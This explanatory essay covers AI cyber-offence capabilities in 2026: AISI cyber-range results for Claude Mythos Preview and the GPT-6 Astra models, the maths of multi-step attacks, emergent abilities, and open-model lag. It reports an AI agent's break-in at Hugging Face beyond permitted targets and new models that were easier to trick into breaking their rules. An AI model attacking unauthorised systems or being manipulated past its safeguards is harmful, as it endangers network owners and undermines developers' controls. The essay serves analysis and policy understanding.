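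Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan once, and neither government has explained how the other could check compliance. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times, quotes a broader principle, that AI should always remain under human control.

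A warning channel could stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, and shared testing methods might later help inspectors verify an agreement on pace, but none of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The most immediate restriction came on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department limited remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China objected to the rule, which is meant to slow a competitor's AI industry. The American companies that had asked their government to slow them down remained free to continue.

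## AI in cyber operations: steady scores and sudden abilities

Cyber operations are attempts to break into computer networks, usually to spy or cause damage, or to stop others from doing so. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and criminals carry them out, as do security firms that businesses hire to test their defences. In 2026, AI models sold mainly for programming and office work began to take over simulated company networks without human help. This ability appeared within months, although the models' general test scores had been rising at a nearly constant rate.

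### An index that rises in a straight line

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a benchmark can't show whether they are still improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This lets Epoch compare models released years apart, even if the early tests are too easy for the later models.

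Progress on the index sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Another Epoch AI calculation, which starts that September with the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer), gives 14 points a year. The table compares some of the record-setting models with a straight line that starts at the first of them and rises 14 points a year.

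| Model | Released | Index score | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 136.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 144.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 149.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 153.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 157.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 161.0 |

GPT-5.5 Pro has the largest gap, 2.5 points, or about two months of progress. The 2026 scores have a margin of error of roughly three points, so their small lead over the line may be due to chance.

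The index's scale is arbitrary. The straight line shows that models pass harder tests at a regular pace, but one 14-point rise may be far more useful to people than another.

### The first complete attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, builds simulated networks to test how well models can attack them. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a small company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it.

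Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

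With so few attempts, the newer version's better result could be luck. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing each attempt, their totals would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that simulation before.

Both networks were easy targets. AISI gave the models access at the start, nobody was defending the networks, and AISI did not penalize the models for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

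Mythos Preview's advantage was in carrying out many steps in sequence, and it stood out much less on short tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that the model completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level challenges, about as many as several rivals.

### How far ahead of the trend it was

AISI also estimates the length of the longest cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

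Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could manage tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes, under AISI's limits on computing. If that length had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached about 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview instead completed every task in the collection that would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The comparison is rough because other models may already have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5 in September.

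AISI said it was unclear whether the two models had started a faster trend or were an isolated break from the old one. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12, so it couldn't tell where Mythos Preview's limit was. Many of the human completion times were also experts' estimates.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

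Seven months is far short of AI Impacts' ten years, but ten years of progress is a very large gain on a trend this steep. If the length of tasks a model can manage doubles every 4.7 months, ten years is more than 25 doublings. To be ten years ahead of the trend, a model expected to manage 16-minute tasks would have to manage tasks that take a person about 1,500 years.

Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch AI partly agrees. It found a clear advance in exploiting software flaws but much less evidence of an advance in finding them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had apparently already found most of curl's flaws.

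### Thirty-two steps in a row

A model that has to get every step right can improve slightly at each one and much more at the whole task. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps is:

P = pⁿ

The table applies this to 32 steps. The last column assumes that an attempt ends at the first failure.

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
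|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

Raising the success rate on single steps from 90% to 98% is a modest gain, but it makes a complete attack about fifteen times as likely to succeed.

AISI's results provide a rough check on the formula. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to about 95.3% success at each step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 corresponds to about 97.6%. The failure rate per step would then have halved, from 4.7% to 2.4%. The formula predicts that Opus 4.6 should finish 21% of the time and Mythos Preview 46%, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts and Mythos Preview finished three. Both did worse than predicted, perhaps because the later steps were harder or because some attempts used up their computing budget.

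Still, someone could have seen from Opus 4.6's average alone that a complete attack was close, but not from the number of models that had finished, which was zero until April.

Models can also recover from mistakes. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of steps on the first try, notices when it has failed and gets one more independent try. Its success rate per step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing all 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. A model that learns to check its own work could therefore appear to have suddenly learned to attack networks.

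The steps in a real task aren't fully independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models long chains of very simple steps and found that a model became more likely to make a mistake after seeing its own earlier ones. This effect would make progress look even more sudden than the formula suggests, because a model that makes fewer early mistakes is also more reliable later. Reasoning models largely avoided the effect.

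Benchmarks can make steady progress look sudden even without long chains of steps. Epoch AI finds that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its capability index rises, with slow gains at first, then fast ones, then slow ones again near the top. If the index rises 14 points a year, going from a score of 10% to 90% takes under eight months on a benchmark where those scores are 9 index points apart, and just over two years where they are 30 index points apart.

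### The argument over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about sudden abilities in AI well before these cyber tests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost nothing right, but a version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better.

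Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from how the tests were scored. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is correct, so the chance of a correct answer follows the same formula as the chance of completing the 32-step attack. When they gave partial credit, the models improved smoothly. They also found that, in a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring methods that gave no partial credit.

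Wei answered that people who ask for 15 + 23 want 38, and that partial credit for 37 is not much use to them. The two sides were mostly answering different questions. Partial credit is better for predicting when an ability will arrive, but someone who relies on the answer cares whether it is right.

Later research found that marking doesn't fully explain sudden abilities. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same small networks from different random starting points. On some tasks, each copy either learned a general method or didn't, with little in between, and larger networks were more likely to learn it. A researcher who trains only one network of each size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough even though the chance of learning the method had changed gradually.

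The cyber tests of 2026 fit Schaeffer's explanation fairly well, since the average number of steps rose less abruptly than the number of complete attacks. But Wei's reply is at least as important here, because a network's owner suffers most from a complete attack. Still, an intruder who gets halfway may already have stolen something, so the average number of steps also measures real harm.

### From High to Critical in seven months

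OpenAI rates the dangers of its models on its own scale, the Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. It also rated GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, as High. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for its coming model GPT-6 Astra, and in September it confirmed that rating.

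OpenAI calls a model Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. A model can meet this definition by a small margin, so a change of rating doesn't prove that ability jumped. OpenAI also wrote the definition and did the rating itself.

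Outside tests give a better idea of the change. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on short tasks. Irregular reports that success rates rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evading defences.

AISI also compared the same two models on Zero Energy, a much harder simulation that it had spent five months building. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional research company, with automated defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run.

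| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that a model is perfectly reliable, because a model that succeeds only 78% of the time would still get that result in about one of every twenty sets of 12 runs. But the difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, released only two months earlier, is far too large to be luck.

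It also surprised the people who had built the test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, reports that AISI had kept raising its forecasts during the year and that progress had still exceeded them. AISI knew that cyber skills were improving quickly but misjudged when models would be able to pass this test.

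Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human team was watching the network, and that one important Windows protection was off.

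The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it added that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that Irregular also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the 15 hardest challenges, against fully protected targets, remained unsolved. That seems to conflict with a Critical rating, which requires success against well-protected targets, but OpenAI's definition gives no measurable standard for what counts as well protected.

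### A by-product of better programming

Anthropic said in April that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these abilities, and that they had come from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. This is plausible, because a programmer who repairs software has to read unfamiliar code, notice where it goes wrong and test a theory about why, and someone looking for a way to break in does much the same.

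OpenAI, by contrast, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had directly trained to find software flaws. It has since released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised security research (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Some of that training was meant to keep the model to targets the researcher had permission to test, to prevent another break-in like the one at the AI company Hugging Face in July.

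Some developers train models for cyber skill, at least for defence, but the models that solved Zero Energy were general-purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the newer of them as "a new standard for professional work" and emphasises documents, programming and using a computer. The model could also attack networks, and its development was paid for by businesses that wanted professional work done cheaply.

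We can't tell from scores whether an AI's cyber ability came from deliberate training or was a by-product of other progress. In April, GPT-5.5 was almost exactly on the trend line for Epoch AI's general index but about three months ahead on the cyber index. Security training could explain the difference, but so could faster progress in programming than in other subjects. Christiano's argument about competition may not apply here, because customers were paying for good code much more than for successful attacks.

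### What armed forces gain

The tests leave out getting into the network and avoiding its defenders, which are both parts of a real attack. An amateur with an AI model may fail at either. Military cyber units already employ people who can do both, and they could leave the long remaining work to a model. Help Net Security reports that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and that human guidance could improve the models' results.

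The cost of AI may matter more to armed forces than its skill, since they already have experts, but not many. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a hundred successful attacks on networks like Zero Energy would require about $17,000 of computing. A state could try to attack far more targets than its experts have time for, although real networks vary and some attacks would fail.

Commercial demand has therefore probably given armed forces an important new ability in less than a year. It is unclear how well it works against people who fight back. Irregular's nearly unchanged result for evasion is a reason for doubt, and states keep most of their cyber operations secret. Still, the break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can get into a real company's systems.

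### Restricted access and the lag of open models

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of the increase may have come from the extra spending, because earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for as much searching.

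OpenAI sells its Astra models to the public but trains them to refuse dangerous requests. It tightened the limits for GPT-6.2 in November, and Infobae reports that this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. In early tests the new models were also easier to trick into breaking their rules, and OpenAI adjusted the limits again. A developer that restricts its model loses some paying customers, who may go to rivals.

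Such restrictions do not work on open models, which anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's knowledge. The lag between the best restricted models and the best open ones therefore limits how long the restrictions can help. AISI measured this lag at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The general index suggests a shorter lag in 2026. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, scored 157.3. The leading models had first passed that level in March, just over four months earlier. The margin of error on Kimi K3's score makes the lag uncertain by about two months either way.

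If open models stay four to ten months behind, one will match GPT-6 Astra's abilities between January and July 2027. The lag could be longer for complete attacks, because a model that is slightly less reliable at each step finishes far fewer attacks. Until an open model catches up, organisations with early access to restricted models have a chance to repair the flaws those models find.
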